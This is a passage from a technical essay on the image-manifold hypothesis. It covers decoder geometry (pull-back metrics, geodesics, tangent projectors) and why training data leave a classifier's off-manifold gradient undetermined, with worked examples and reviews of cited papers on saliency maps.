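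Because of this dependence on scale, a saliency map splits into tangent and normal parts differently at different noise levels. In the Gaussian example, the direction with variance 0.01 counts as normal at t = 0.1 and as tangent at t = 0.001. If a classifier's gradient points along that direction, the fraction of it in tangent space is close to 0 at the first noise level and close to 1 at the second. Such a fraction is hard to interpret without the noise level.

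### Predicting clean images or noise

Another argument for the manifold hypothesis comes from the design of image generators. Many recent models mix a clean image x with noise ε to get z = (1 − t)x + tε, where t now runs from 0 to 1. The network can predict the clean image, the noise or the velocity v = ε − x. Given z and t, any one of these determines the other two (for example, x = z − tv), so the choice would make no difference for a perfect network.

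The choice matters a great deal for transformers, which cut an image into square patches and convert each one into a fixed-length vector. As Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, Li and He showed in 2025 that a plain transformer can generate good images directly from large patches if it predicts the clean image and compresses each patch strongly. Li and He argued that this works because clean images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, while noise fills the whole space.

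*One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) tested this with models that generate an image in a single step. One version predicted a denoised image and the other an average velocity. On images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 48 numbers per patch, the two did about equally well, with FID scores of 3.80 and 3.82 (lower is better). On images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 768 numbers per patch, denoised-image prediction scored 9.56, while velocity prediction failed, scoring 164.89. With an improved training objective, denoised-image prediction still worked for patches of 12,288 numbers, although the network represented each patch with only 768 numbers.

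The same pattern appears on data of known dimension. Roheda and colleagues placed a one-dimensional spiral in spaces of dimension D = 2, 32 and 512. When networks predicted noise or velocity, the distance between the points they generated and the spiral grew with D in most cases, by a factor of ten to more than a thousand. When the same networks predicted clean data, the distance stayed within about three times its value at D = 2.

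But these results would also be expected if clean images were merely compressible. In the Gaussian example, the data fill all four dimensions. Suppose a network can output only two of those directions. It misses about 0.01 per cent of the total variance if it predicts clean data using the two directions of largest variance, but half if it predicts noise, which is equally strong in every direction.

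Photographs resemble this example, because most of their variance is in broad patterns of light and dark. The experiments show that a network with limited capacity can represent clean patches much more easily than noisy ones, but not whether the patches lie near a curved surface or a flat subspace, or just vary much less in some directions than in others. The test on artificial data in *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* can't distinguish these cases either, because its two-dimensional dataset lies on a flat plane in the larger space. A more informative control would be to train the same networks on Gaussian images with the same variances as photographs. If clean prediction had the same advantage there, we wouldn't need a manifold to explain it.

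Roheda and colleagues say that real images concentrate near a manifold rather than exactly on it, and they call the manifold's low dimension an empirical and conjectural premise. They support this premise partly by pointing out that networks which compress patches work well, but they also use the premise to explain why those networks work well.

Their theory also concerns single patches, so, like the Klein bottle result, it does not establish the dimension of whole images. Their smaller models compress each patch from 768 numbers to 128, but an image has 256 patches, so describing it can still take up to 32,768 numbers.

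## The Riemannian geometry of generative models

A decoder is a function f that turns a latent vector z of d numbers into an image f(z) of D pixel values, so the images it can produce form a surface with at most d dimensions in pixel space. Because f is given by a formula, researchers can differentiate it to calculate tangent directions, distances and curvature at any image it produces, even if no similar photographs exist. These calculations describe the decoder's surface, and researchers need other evidence to establish how closely real images follow it.

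### Measuring latent steps by pixel changes

A small change in one latent number may change every pixel value. Dividing these changes by the size of the latent step gives an array the size of the image, as with the chair that turned by a tenth of a degree. There is one such array for each latent number, and together they form the columns of the decoder's Jacobian J, a matrix with D rows and d columns. A small latent step v changes the image by about Jv, and the squared length of that change is

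$$\lVert Jv\rVert^2 = v^\top J^\top J\,v .$$

The matrix JᵀJ is the pull-back metric, a rule that measures steps in latent space by the pixel changes they produce. Riemannian geometry is the study of spaces in which such a rule varies from point to point.

Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, point out that the surface is a d-dimensional manifold if the columns of J are linearly independent at every latent vector. Where the columns are dependent, some change in the latent vector leaves the image the same to first order, and the surface may lose a dimension there. Even with independent columns, the surface can cross itself, because two distant latent vectors may give the same image.

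For example, take a decoder that turns two latent numbers into an image of three pixels:

$$f(z_1,z_2) = (z_1,\; z_2,\; z_1^2), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 2z_1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The surface is a trough, like a sheet of paper bent into a parabola. At z = (1, 0) the columns of J are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0), so

$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A step of 0.01 in z₁ therefore moves the image by about 0.01 × √5 = 0.022, while the same step in z₂ moves it by 0.01. At z = (0, 0), both steps move it by about 0.01.

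### Finding a geodesic

The length of a latent path γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, is the total pixel change along it:

$$L = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma^\top J^\top J\,\dot\gamma}\;dt .$$

A geodesic is a locally shortest path. In the trough, the latent vectors (0, 0) and (2, 4) decode to the images (0, 0, 0) and (2, 4, 4). The straight line between the two latent vectors decodes to a path of length 6.26. The geodesic between the images is 6.13 long and crosses z₂ = 2 at z₁ = 1.33 instead of 1. If we flattened the paper, the geodesic would become a straight line. A straight line through pixel space is shorter, at 6.00, but it leaves the surface. Its midpoint is (1, 2, 2), while the latent vector (1, 2) decodes to (1, 2, 1).

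In practice, researchers minimise the energy of the path instead of its length:

$$E = \frac12\int_0^1 \dot\gamma^\top J^\top J\,\dot\gamma\;dt .$$

A path's length is the same at any speed, so it doesn't determine how to space points along the path. Its energy is lowest at constant speed. For example, a path of length 6 has an energy of 18 at constant speed, but 24 if the first half of the distance takes a quarter of the time. In general, L² ≤ 2E, with equality at constant speed, so the path with the least energy is also a shortest path.

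Shao and colleagues approximate the path by a chain of latent vectors z₀, …, z_T, whose energy is

$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\lVert f(z_{i+1})-f(z_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The search then has four steps:

1. Place the latent vectors at equal intervals on the straight line between the two ends.
2. Decode them, and for each image except the two at the ends, calculate f(z_{i+1}) − 2f(z_i) + f(z_{i−1}). This vector points from the image towards the average of its two neighbours.
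3. Multiply this vector by Jᵀ, which removes its normal part, and move z_i a small distance in the resulting direction.
4. Repeat until the latent vectors barely move.

This search may find only a locally shortest path. For instance, if the images form a ring, a chain that starts on one side may stay there even if the path around the other side is shorter.

### The tangent projector

The Jacobian also splits a saliency map into its tangent and normal parts. Let g be the classifier's gradient at an image on the surface. Its tangent part is the combination Ja of the columns of J that comes closest to g. Setting the derivative of ‖g − Ja‖² with respect to a to zero gives JᵀJa = Jᵀg, and therefore

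$$g_T = J\,(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top g .$$

The matrix J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ is the tangent projector. When it is applied to g, the factor Jᵀg is the gradient of the score with respect to the latent numbers. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹, the inverse of the pull-back metric, corrects for columns of J that differ in length or are not perpendicular.

In the trough at z = (1, 0), suppose the gradient is g = (3, 1, 1). Then Jᵀg = (5, 1). Multiplying by the inverse of the metric gives a = (1, 1), so the tangent part is the sum of the two columns of J, (1, 1, 2). The normal part is (3, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 2) = (2, 0, −1), which is perpendicular to both columns. The tangent part has length √6 and the whole gradient √11, so the fraction in tangent space is about 0.74. This is below the baseline for a random vector, which is √(2/3), or about 0.82, because two of the three directions are tangent.

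### How curved are the learned surfaces?

If a surface is close to flat, it can have latent coordinates in which straight lines are nearly geodesics. Shao and colleagues tested whether straight latent lines are nearly geodesics in variational autoencoders (VAEs). They first trained a VAE on 50,000 points from a saddle-shaped surface in three dimensions. The geodesic between two distant points was about 35 per cent shorter than the path decoded from the straight latent line.

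Shao and colleagues then trained VAEs with 32-dimensional latent spaces on the CelebA faces and the SVHN house numbers. Geodesics were still shorter than straight lines in latent space, but by a smaller margin, and the images along the two paths looked similar. They concluded that the learned surfaces have surprisingly little curvature.

Their best evidence is a test on 400 faces. They calculated the geodesic distance between every pair and checked whether points in a flat space could have the same distances. If they can't, a matrix computed from the distances has negative eigenvalues. This matrix had some, but they were very small compared with the positive ones.

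Shao and colleagues also scored how well each kind of distance groups images with the same label, but this comparison is less informative. On faces, geodesic distances scored 0.778 and straight latent distances scored 0.764, while random labels would give about 0.752 for the four groups. On house numbers, the scores were 0.9025 and 0.9021, while random labels would give about 0.902 for the ten digits. Neither distance grouped the digits usefully, so the tiny difference between their scores is only weak evidence about curvature.

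The search may also have hidden some curvature. To save time, Shao and colleagues replaced Jᵀ in step 3 with the Jacobian of the VAE's encoder, the network that turns images into latent vectors. They state that the search still ends at the same path, but on a geodesic the vector from step 2 is normal to the manifold, and an encoder may respond to changes in that direction. The search would then end at a different path, and the advantage of geodesics over straight lines would look smaller than it is.

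The tangent space can change from image to image even when curvature is low in this sense. The trough has zero curvature, because bending paper doesn't stretch it, yet its tangent plane turns by 63 degrees between z = (0, 0) and z = (1, 0). The fraction of the gradient (3, 1, 1) in tangent space is 0.95 at the first point and 0.74 at the second. Each image therefore needs its own tangent projector, even if the learned surfaces are flat.

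### Adding the decoder's uncertainty

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, reached a different conclusion, that the geometry is more complex than the latent space suggests. They used the fact that a VAE's decoder can give two numbers for each pixel, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which indicates how uncertain the value is. If the pixels vary randomly with these means and standard deviations, the average pull-back metric is

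$$J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma ,$$

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the means and the standard deviations. The second term makes a latent step longer if the uncertainty changes quickly along it. If the uncertainty rises steeply at the edge of the data, this term acts as a wall around them, and shortest paths tend to stay inside.

An ordinary network doesn't produce this rise, because it learns σ only where there are training images and its values elsewhere are arbitrary. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore modelled 1/σ² as a sum of bell-shaped functions centred on clusters of training images. These functions fall towards zero away from the clusters, so σ rises.

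They tested the metric by sorting handwritten digits into groups without using the labels. They used three sets of three digits and scored the results by the F-measure, for which 100 per cent is perfect:

| Digits | Straight latent distance | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

Images along geodesics from a 0 to a 1 also changed more gradually than those along straight lines in latent space, and random walks under the new metric stayed near the data for longer.

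These results are good evidence that the metric is useful, but weak evidence that the images themselves lie on a strongly curved surface. Arvanitidis and colleagues did not report a figure for curvature. They also did not run the clustering with the first term of the metric alone, so the improvement could come mainly from the walls between groups of digits. The shape of those walls also depends on the width chosen for the bell-shaped functions, and they note that this width controls the curvature. Shao and colleagues measured only the surface of decoded images, so both results could be right.

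### Shortcuts across missing data

Hauberg (2018) argues in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* that geodesics are unreliable unless the model accounts for uncertainty. He bends a circle of points into a 1,000-dimensional space, adds some noise, and gives the points two latent coordinates that preserve the circle. A correct geodesic between two points should follow the arc, but several decoders he tested gave paths that crossed the empty middle or strayed from the data.

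Shortest paths can leave the data because of how a decoder behaves where it has no training data. One of Hauberg's decoders blends the training examples near a latent vector, and its output approaches a constant far from all of them. Latent steps there barely change the pixels, so they have almost no length, and a shortest path can use the empty region as what Hauberg calls a "teleport". Another decoder continues in a straight line beyond the data, which makes the surface flat there. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight path between opposite points has length 2 and the arc has length 3.14, so the geodesic goes through the middle. An ordinary neural network had the same problem.

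Photographs of a chair taken from all the way around it form a loop. A path that cuts across the middle of the loop could pass through mixtures of the front and back views instead of showing the chair turning. The same can happen on a path between separate pieces of a dataset, or in an explanation method that follows a geodesic from one image to another.

More data does not solve the problem. Hauberg considers the case of unlimited, noise-free data with correct latent positions. The first kind of decoder then has the right metric at the data, but its geodesics can still pass through regions without data. To keep them on the data, the decoder needs large derivatives in those regions, but the usual training methods favour smooth decoders with small derivatives.

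Accounting for uncertainty helps only if the model estimates it well. Hauberg found that a VAE with an ordinary network for σ still gave almost straight paths, while using the bell-shaped functions from *Latent Space Oddity* instead gave paths close to the arcs. But two reasonable ways of calculating areas on the resulting surface gave clearly different answers, and he described both as somewhat arbitrary.

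This argument is a stronger objection to long paths than to tangent spaces. The tangent projector uses the decoder's derivatives at a single image. If that image is close to many training images, the decoder's behaviour in distant gaps has little effect on those derivatives.

### Latent coordinates are not unique

Two models can produce the same images with the same probabilities but assign them different latent vectors. Hauberg gives an example that works for any VAE with normally distributed latent vectors. It rotates each latent vector z about the origin by sin(π‖z‖) radians and makes the decoder undo the rotation before producing an image. The angle depends only on the vector's distance from the origin, so the latent vectors keep the same distribution and the new model is exactly as good as the old one.

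Distances between latent vectors do change. In two dimensions, for example, (0.5, 0) rotates by one radian to about (0.27, 0.42), while (1, 0) stays where it is. The distance between them rises from 0.5 to about 0.84, although the vectors still produce the same two images. Statisticians call such distances not identifiable, because even unlimited data could not determine them.

The pull-back metric avoids this problem because it measures changes in the image. The tangent projector does too. A change of latent coordinates replaces J with JB, where B is an invertible d by d matrix, and the factors of B cancel:

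$$JB\,(B^\top J^\top J B)^{-1}B^\top J^\top = J\,(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top .$$

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, turn this idea into a general theorem. They prove that two models with the same distribution of images agree on the lengths of paths, angles, volumes, curvature and geodesic distances, provided that:

- the latent space is closed and bounded,
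- the decoders are smooth and never give the same image for two latent vectors,
- the columns of each Jacobian are linearly independent everywhere,
- both decoders produce the same surface.

Ordinary VAEs may violate the second condition, though Syrota and colleagues say that diffusion models and normalizing flows, which use invertible functions, satisfy it. The last condition, that both models have learned the same surface, is the most important for interpreting the result. The theorem removes the ambiguity of the coordinates but gives no reason to believe that real images lie on that surface. Syrota and colleagues also prove that ordinary latent distances are identifiable only if the surface is flat.

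Syrota and colleagues tested whether the result holds approximately for trained networks. They trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. The models of three classes of MNIST digits had decoders that met the conditions, while the models of CelebA faces had decoders that might map different latent points to the same image. On both datasets, geodesic distances varied less between models, relative to their averages, than straight-line distances in latent space did.

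The statistical evidence that geodesic distances vary less is strong. The t-statistics of −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces are large enough to reject the opposite hypothesis. The paper's table is confusing because it gives a p-value of 1.00 for the null hypothesis that geodesic distances vary less, and failing to reject that hypothesis does not support it.

In the CelebA experiment, Syrota and colleagues trained eight decoders per model and used the differences between them to estimate uncertainty. In the example they show, the images along the geodesic were still very similar to those along the straight latent line. This gives some support to Shao and colleagues' result on curvature for faces, and suggests that adding uncertainty does not always make the paths bend noticeably.

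### Alternatives to pixel distance

The pull-back metric inherits the faults of pixel distance. For example, shifting a pattern of fine stripes by one pixel produces a large distance between the two images. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distance between images directly affects the result, and their theorem does not determine which distance to use.

Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Pulling back information geometry*, compare the probability distributions that the decoder assigns to the pixels. Their Fisher-Rao metric treats two latent vectors as close if it is hard to tell which of them produced an observed image. For a decoder with normally distributed pixel values, each pixel contributes

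$$\frac{d\mu^2 + 2\,d\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}$$

to the squared length of a small step. A slight change in brightness counts half as much when σ is 10 levels as when it is 5. The method also works for decoders that give other kinds of output, such as the probability that a pixel is white.

On handwritten 1s, the Fisher-Rao metric was about as good as the ordinary pull-back metric at finding paths that followed the data. Making the decoder uncertain away from the data mattered more than the choice of metric. Arvanitidis and colleagues say that both approaches need accurate uncertainty estimates and that nobody has a principled way to ensure them.

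*A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric* (Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf, 2021) proposes a metric that takes less computation. It uses a trained model of how densely the latent vectors of real images are packed, and makes steps longer where the density is low. This avoids calculating the decoder's Jacobian, but the metric stretches all directions at a point equally, so two equal-sized latent changes from that point get the same length even if one alters the whole picture and the other barely alters it. The metric is also based on ordinary latent distance, so the rotation in Hauberg's example would change its geodesics.

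Diffusion models can be used to measure distance without a short latent vector. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) measures the length of a small step by how much the model's score changes. If H is the matrix of the score's derivatives, a small step v has squared length vᵀHᵀHv. For the data on a horizontal line, with noise of variance 0.0001, a step of 0.01 along the line changes the score by about 0.01, while the same step away from the line changes it by about 100. The step away from the line is therefore about 10,000 times as long under this metric, so geodesics follow the line closely.

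This metric worked poorly without noise, probably because the network had memorised individual training images and its score varied too erratically. The method therefore converts the two images to a chosen noise level, finds the geodesic between them at that level and converts the results back to clean images. The geometry, like the effective dimension, depends on the noise level.

*Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) tests another metric based on the score's derivatives. It uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 to produce nine images between each pair of real ones, and compares geodesics under this metric with straight lines, paths along a sphere and geodesics under a metric based on Fisher information. The new metric's geodesics preserved fine details of the original images throughout. Paths along a sphere gave sharper images than straight lines but did worse than both kinds of geodesic.

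Better intermediate images are indirect evidence about the manifold. Stable Diffusion works on compressed versions of images, so distances in its space are not pixel distances. These metrics also make some directions longer than others, but they don't classify directions as tangent or normal. To split a saliency map into tangent and normal parts, a researcher would still have to choose a cut-off, much as Stanczuk and colleagues do when they look for the biggest drop between singular values.

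### Which properties come from the data

We cannot learn the intrinsic dimension of the data from a decoder's surface, because the designer chooses the number of latent variables. For the CelebA face images, Shao and colleagues chose 32 and Syrota and colleagues chose 64. Syrota and colleagues checked that the columns of their decoder's Jacobian were linearly independent, so their surface has 64 dimensions whether or not the faces vary in that many ways.

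The tangent directions near training images depend more directly on the data, since the decoder has to reproduce many similar images there. But a VAE usually reproduces a photograph only approximately, often with some blur. The decoder's Jacobian gives the tangent space at the blurred copy, while the classifier's gradient is computed at the original. If the decoder has left out fine texture, natural changes in texture wrongly count as normal to the manifold, and the measured fraction of the gradient in the tangent space is too low.

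Where a geodesic crosses a gap between training images, its path depends mostly on how the decoder extrapolates and how the researcher models the decoder's uncertainty. Agreement between retrained models is weak evidence that this path is right, because networks of the same design can all produce the same wrong path.

A learned surface can also be useful without being accurate. Song and Itti (2025), in *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models*, train a VAE on real images and use the pull-back metric with uncertainty to represent the natural image manifold. For each generated image, they use similar real images to estimate the closest point on the manifold. They then use the difference between the two to identify which of 27 kinds of generator produced the image. This worked better than earlier methods. But an inaccurate surface could work just as well if images from different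 generators differ from it in different ways.

Real images whose order is known provide a more direct test. *Be Tangential to Manifold* checks its geodesics against video frames, which show what lies between two images. To test tangent spaces, one could photograph a chair before and after a very small turn and project the difference between the photographs onto the span of the columns of J. If the projection preserved most of the difference, the decoder would have the right tangent direction for that turn, but its other directions could still be unnatural.

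## Why training data do not determine a classifier's gradient off the manifold

Training adjusts a classifier according to its outputs on the training images. If those images all lie on a manifold, many classifiers give the same outputs on it but respond differently to changes that move an image off it. The component of the gradient normal to the manifold describes those responses, so even unlimited data from the manifold would not determine that component.

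### Functions that are zero on the manifold

Let S be the classifier's score for some class, and let h be any smooth function that is zero at every point of the manifold. A second classifier with the score S + h gives the same outputs on every natural image, so it has the same training and test error. The gradient of its score is ∇S + ∇h. Since h is zero along the manifold, its derivative in every tangent direction is zero there, so ∇h is normal to the manifold. At each point of the manifold, the two gradients therefore have the same tangent part but can have different normal parts.

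For example, the function h = c(x₃ − x₁²) is zero for any number c on the trough-shaped surface from the previous section, whose points have the form (x₁, x₂, x₁²). The gradient of h at the point (1, 0, 1) is c(−2, 0, 1). The classifier's gradient there, (3, 1, 1), has the normal part (2, 0, −1). Adding h with c = 1 to the classifier cancels the normal part and raises the fraction in tangent space from 0.74 to 1. Adding h with c = −9 instead makes the normal part ten times as long and lowers the fraction to 0.11. All three classifiers give the same output everywhere on the trough.

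Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that the same freedom exists on any smooth manifold. Given a classifier's values on the manifold and any smoothly varying choice for the normal part of the gradient, there is a smooth function on pixel space that has both. The proof uses coordinates that flatten the manifold near each point, adds a term linear in the normal coordinates, and joins the local functions with smoothly varying weights.

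The theorem covers all smooth functions, but some kinds of classifier can't produce the function it requires. For example, a linear classifier's values on the trough determine its gradient, because the only linear function that is zero on the whole trough is zero everywhere. Deep networks are much more flexible, so the argument applies to them more directly.

In practice, the data do not completely determine the tangent part either, because training and testing use finitely many images. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that tiny ripples in a function can change its gradient greatly. For example, adding 0.001 sin(10,000x₁) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001, but changes its derivative by up to 10. The data determine the tangent part only if we also assume that the classifier varies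 smoothly between images.

### A linear classifier

The non-uniqueness argument doesn't predict which normal part training will produce. For a linear classifier, He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, show that it can simply be left over from the start of training. Suppose each image has two pixel values, every training image has x₂ = 0, and the classifier is

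$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 .$$

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the training loss L with respect to it. For w₂, this derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,x_2 = 0 ,$$

so training never moves w₂. If w₁ ends at 2 and w₂ began at 3, the gradient of the trained classifier is (2, 3), and its fraction in tangent space is 0.55. If w₂ began at −1 instead, the gradient is (2, −1) and the fraction is 0.89. The second pixel is the more important one in the first saliency map and the less important one in the second, although it was zero in every training image.

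The leftover part grows with the number of normal directions. Take D = 1,024, d = 10 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.05, and suppose that training gives the tangent part a length of 1. The 1,014 normal weights keep their initial values, so the normal part has a length of about 0.05 × √1,014 = 1.59. The fraction in tangent space is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1.59^2}} \approx 0.53 .$$

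This fraction is well above the baseline of 0.10 for a random vector, even though the normal part consists entirely of initial noise. A fraction above the baseline therefore doesn't show that the normal part is related to the images.

The fraction doesn't necessarily shrink with larger images, because designers usually give the initial weights a smaller standard deviation when there are more inputs. If the standard deviation stayed the same, the fraction would be about 0.05 for 150,528 pixel values. If the standard deviation is 1/√D, the normal part has a length of about 1 for any large D, and the fraction is about 0.71.

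Training leaves w₂ unchanged only because the line of images passes through the origin. If every image had x₂ = 1, w₂ would act like a bias, a constant added to the output, and training would change it. If the classifier also had a bias term, the data would still determine only the sum of w₂ and that bias.

### Weight decay and small initial weights

Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This multiplies w₂ by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, w₂ falls from 3 to about 1.1 after 10,000 steps and to about 0.0001 after 100,000. The data keep w₁ close to 2, so the gradient becomes almost entirely tangent to the manifold.

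*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes the end point of this process. With squared error and weight decay, the best weight vector of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of the training images. If the images lie on a flat subspace through the origin, so does the weight vector, and its normal part is zero. This is much less reassuring for photographs, because a weighted sum of images from a curved manifold may point in any direction. For instance, the weighted sums of images on the trough fill all three dimensions.

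Small initial weights have a similar effect without the extra training time. In the example with 1,024 pixel values, reducing their standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the fraction from 0.53 to 0.99. But neither method adds information about how the classifier should respond off the manifold. Both make the normal part small because the designer prefers small weights, and the images are equally compatible with a large normal part.

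### A two-layer network

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a similar result for a simple neural network. Each of its m hidden units computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then adds these outputs with weights of ±1/√m. Training changes only the pixel weights, whose initial values have variance 1/D. The images lie on a flat d-dimensional subspace through the origin.

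At an image where k of the m units have a non-negative sum, the normal part of the gradient satisfies

$$\lVert g_N\rVert \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k}{2m}\cdot\frac{D-d}{D}}$$

with probability at least 1 − e^(−(D−d)/16). For D = 1,024, d = 10 and half the units active, the normal part has a length of at least 0.50. The bound holds for any number of training images and any length of training.

The proof follows the linear case. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training images, which lies in the subspace. The part of the weights normal to the subspace therefore stays at its random initial value. The gradient's normal part is a sum of k of these random vectors, each multiplied by ±1/√m. They are unlikely to cancel in so many dimensions.

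Melamed and colleagues also prove an upper bound of twice this length. The bound is proportional to the size of the initial weights, and weight decay multiplies it by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ after T training steps. They also tested a three-layer network on handwritten digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. When the first layer's initial weights were smaller, altering the predicted class required a larger change normal to that subspace but almost the same change tangent to it.

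This suggests that the effect of initial weights extends to deeper networks, but the projection made the data exactly flat. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one image may be tangent at another, so training can move weights in many more directions. If the network is flexible enough, the data still don't determine the normal part of the gradient, but that part need not consist of initial weights.

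### Images near a manifold

Real images vary at least slightly in nearly every direction. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10's pixel space account for 95 per cent of the variance. The other 2,856 account for the remaining 5 per cent, so they provide only a little information about the classifier's weights.

In the linear example, suppose x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, while x₂ is unrelated to the label and has a standard deviation of σ = 0.01. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, each step removes about 10 per cent of the remaining error in w₁ but only 0.001 per cent of the error in w₂. Halving the error takes about 7 steps for w₁ and 69,000 for w₂. The number of steps needed for w₂ grows as 1/σ², but the data still provide some information about w₂ unless σ is zero.

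Longer training doesn't remove all the error, because the best-fitting w₂ also depends on chance patterns in the sample. He and colleagues prove that with N images this w₂ is of order 1/(σ√N), times a constant that depends on how far the labels depart from a linear function of x₁. For σ = 0.01, the factor 1/(σ√N) is 1 with 10,000 images and 0.1 with a million. In their experiments, nonlinear networks needed many more images than linear ones to keep the normal derivative small.

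Directions with little variance may also contain useful information. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds, and only the beak distinguishes those. Haldar and colleagues prove for linear models that learning along a low-variance direction, such as the beak, takes longer than learning along a high-variance one, by a factor equal to the ratio of their variances. The loss can already be small before the model learns to use the beak, because wing length is enough for most cases.

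They tested this idea by training ordinary classifiers for far longer than usual. On handwritten digits, the loss was close to zero after about 10 passes through the data, but accuracy on images altered to mislead the network kept rising over 1,000 passes. Slow learning in low-variance directions would produce this result, but the test did not separate changes normal to the manifold from changes tangent to it. The attack also follows the gradient of the loss, which becomes tiny when a network is very confident, so part of the rise may mean only that the attack became less effective. Networks with batch normalization, a common component that rescales the signals between layers, did not improve with longer training.

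### A shift shared by all classes

Saliency maps have another source of ambiguity that has nothing to do with the manifold. Most classifiers produce a number called a logit for each class, and then convert the logits S₁, …, S_C into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} .$$

As Srinivas and Fleuret point out, adding the same function q(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by e^q(x), so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. But the gradient of every logit changes by ∇q. Suppose the logits for two classes are 2x₁ and −2x₁. Adding −2x₁ to both gives 0 and −4x₁. The first class now has a blank saliency map, although the classifier still assigns every input the same probabilities as before.

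Tangent directions offer no protection, because q may vary along the manifold as well as away from it. The remedy is to explain an output that the shift doesn't affect, such as a probability, the loss or the difference between two logits. The gradient of the log-probability, for instance, is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j ,$$

in which ∇q cancels because the probabilities add up to 1. This choice doesn't remove the freedom off the manifold, since a function that is zero on the manifold can still be added to one logit alone.

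*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) illustrates the difference on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. Changing the logits without changing the probabilities strongly distorted heatmaps based on logits but did not affect those based on probabilities.

Probabilities also have a disadvantage, because the gradient of the log-probability is close to zero when p_c is close to 1. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can then dominate the gradient. Using the difference between two logits avoids this problem, but the user must choose which other class to compare. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that researchers often fail to distinguish between explaining logits and probabilities. In its tests, methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, while results for plain gradient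 methods fluctuated between the two.

Logit gradients often look structured, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class's logit may behave like the log density of images in that class, in which case its gradient would resemble the score of that density. On CIFAR-100, training a network to strengthen this resemblance made its gradient maps clearer, and training it to weaken the resemblance made them noisier. If they are right, a clear map may partly show what images of a class look like rather than what distinguishes them from other classes.

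### Tangent projection

Anders and colleagues show that people can alter a model to make its saliency maps misleading while barely changing its predictions. Their remedy, which follows from the non-uniqueness argument, applies the tangent projector to the gradient and keeps only g_T. Any two classifiers that agree on the whole manifold then have the same map. In the linear example, the projected gradient is (2, 0) whatever the initial value of w₂.

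When a method processes the gradient further, projecting its finished map onto the tangent space can leave in some of the part that the data do not determine. Suppose images lie on the line through the origin and (1, 2), so the direction (2, −1) is normal. At the image (1, 2), Input × Gradient turns a normal part of (2, −1) into (2, −2), which is not perpendicular to the line, so projection would not remove all of it. Anders and colleagues modify the projector for such methods. Integrated Gradients is harder to correct because its straight path usually leaves a curved manifold, and at points off the manifold the data directly constrain neither the tangential nor the normal part of the gradient.

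Projection also requires the tangent space, which nobody knows exactly for photographs. For handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a plane to each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, where the neighbours were too far apart for this method, they trained an autoencoder and used its decoder's Jacobian, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the same task for ImageNet as challenging and computationally demanding.

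The projected maps were less noisy than the originals. We would expect this if much of the normal part is random, but projecting onto any smooth set of directions could also make a map look cleaner.

Errors in the estimated tangent space matter more when the normal part of the gradient is large. If the estimated tangent direction in the linear example is tilted 5 degrees towards x₂, the gradient (2, 3) projects to a length of 2.25 instead of 2. If w₂ had started at 30, the length would be 4.6, and more than half of it would come from the initial weight.

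Using the wrong dimension causes a similar error. In the example with 1,024 pixel values and d = 10, suppose a researcher projects onto 400 directions that include the correct ten. The extra 390 add a random part with a length of about 0.99, almost as long as the part the data determine. Estimates of d for photographs are much further apart than 10 and 400.

### The normal part as model behaviour

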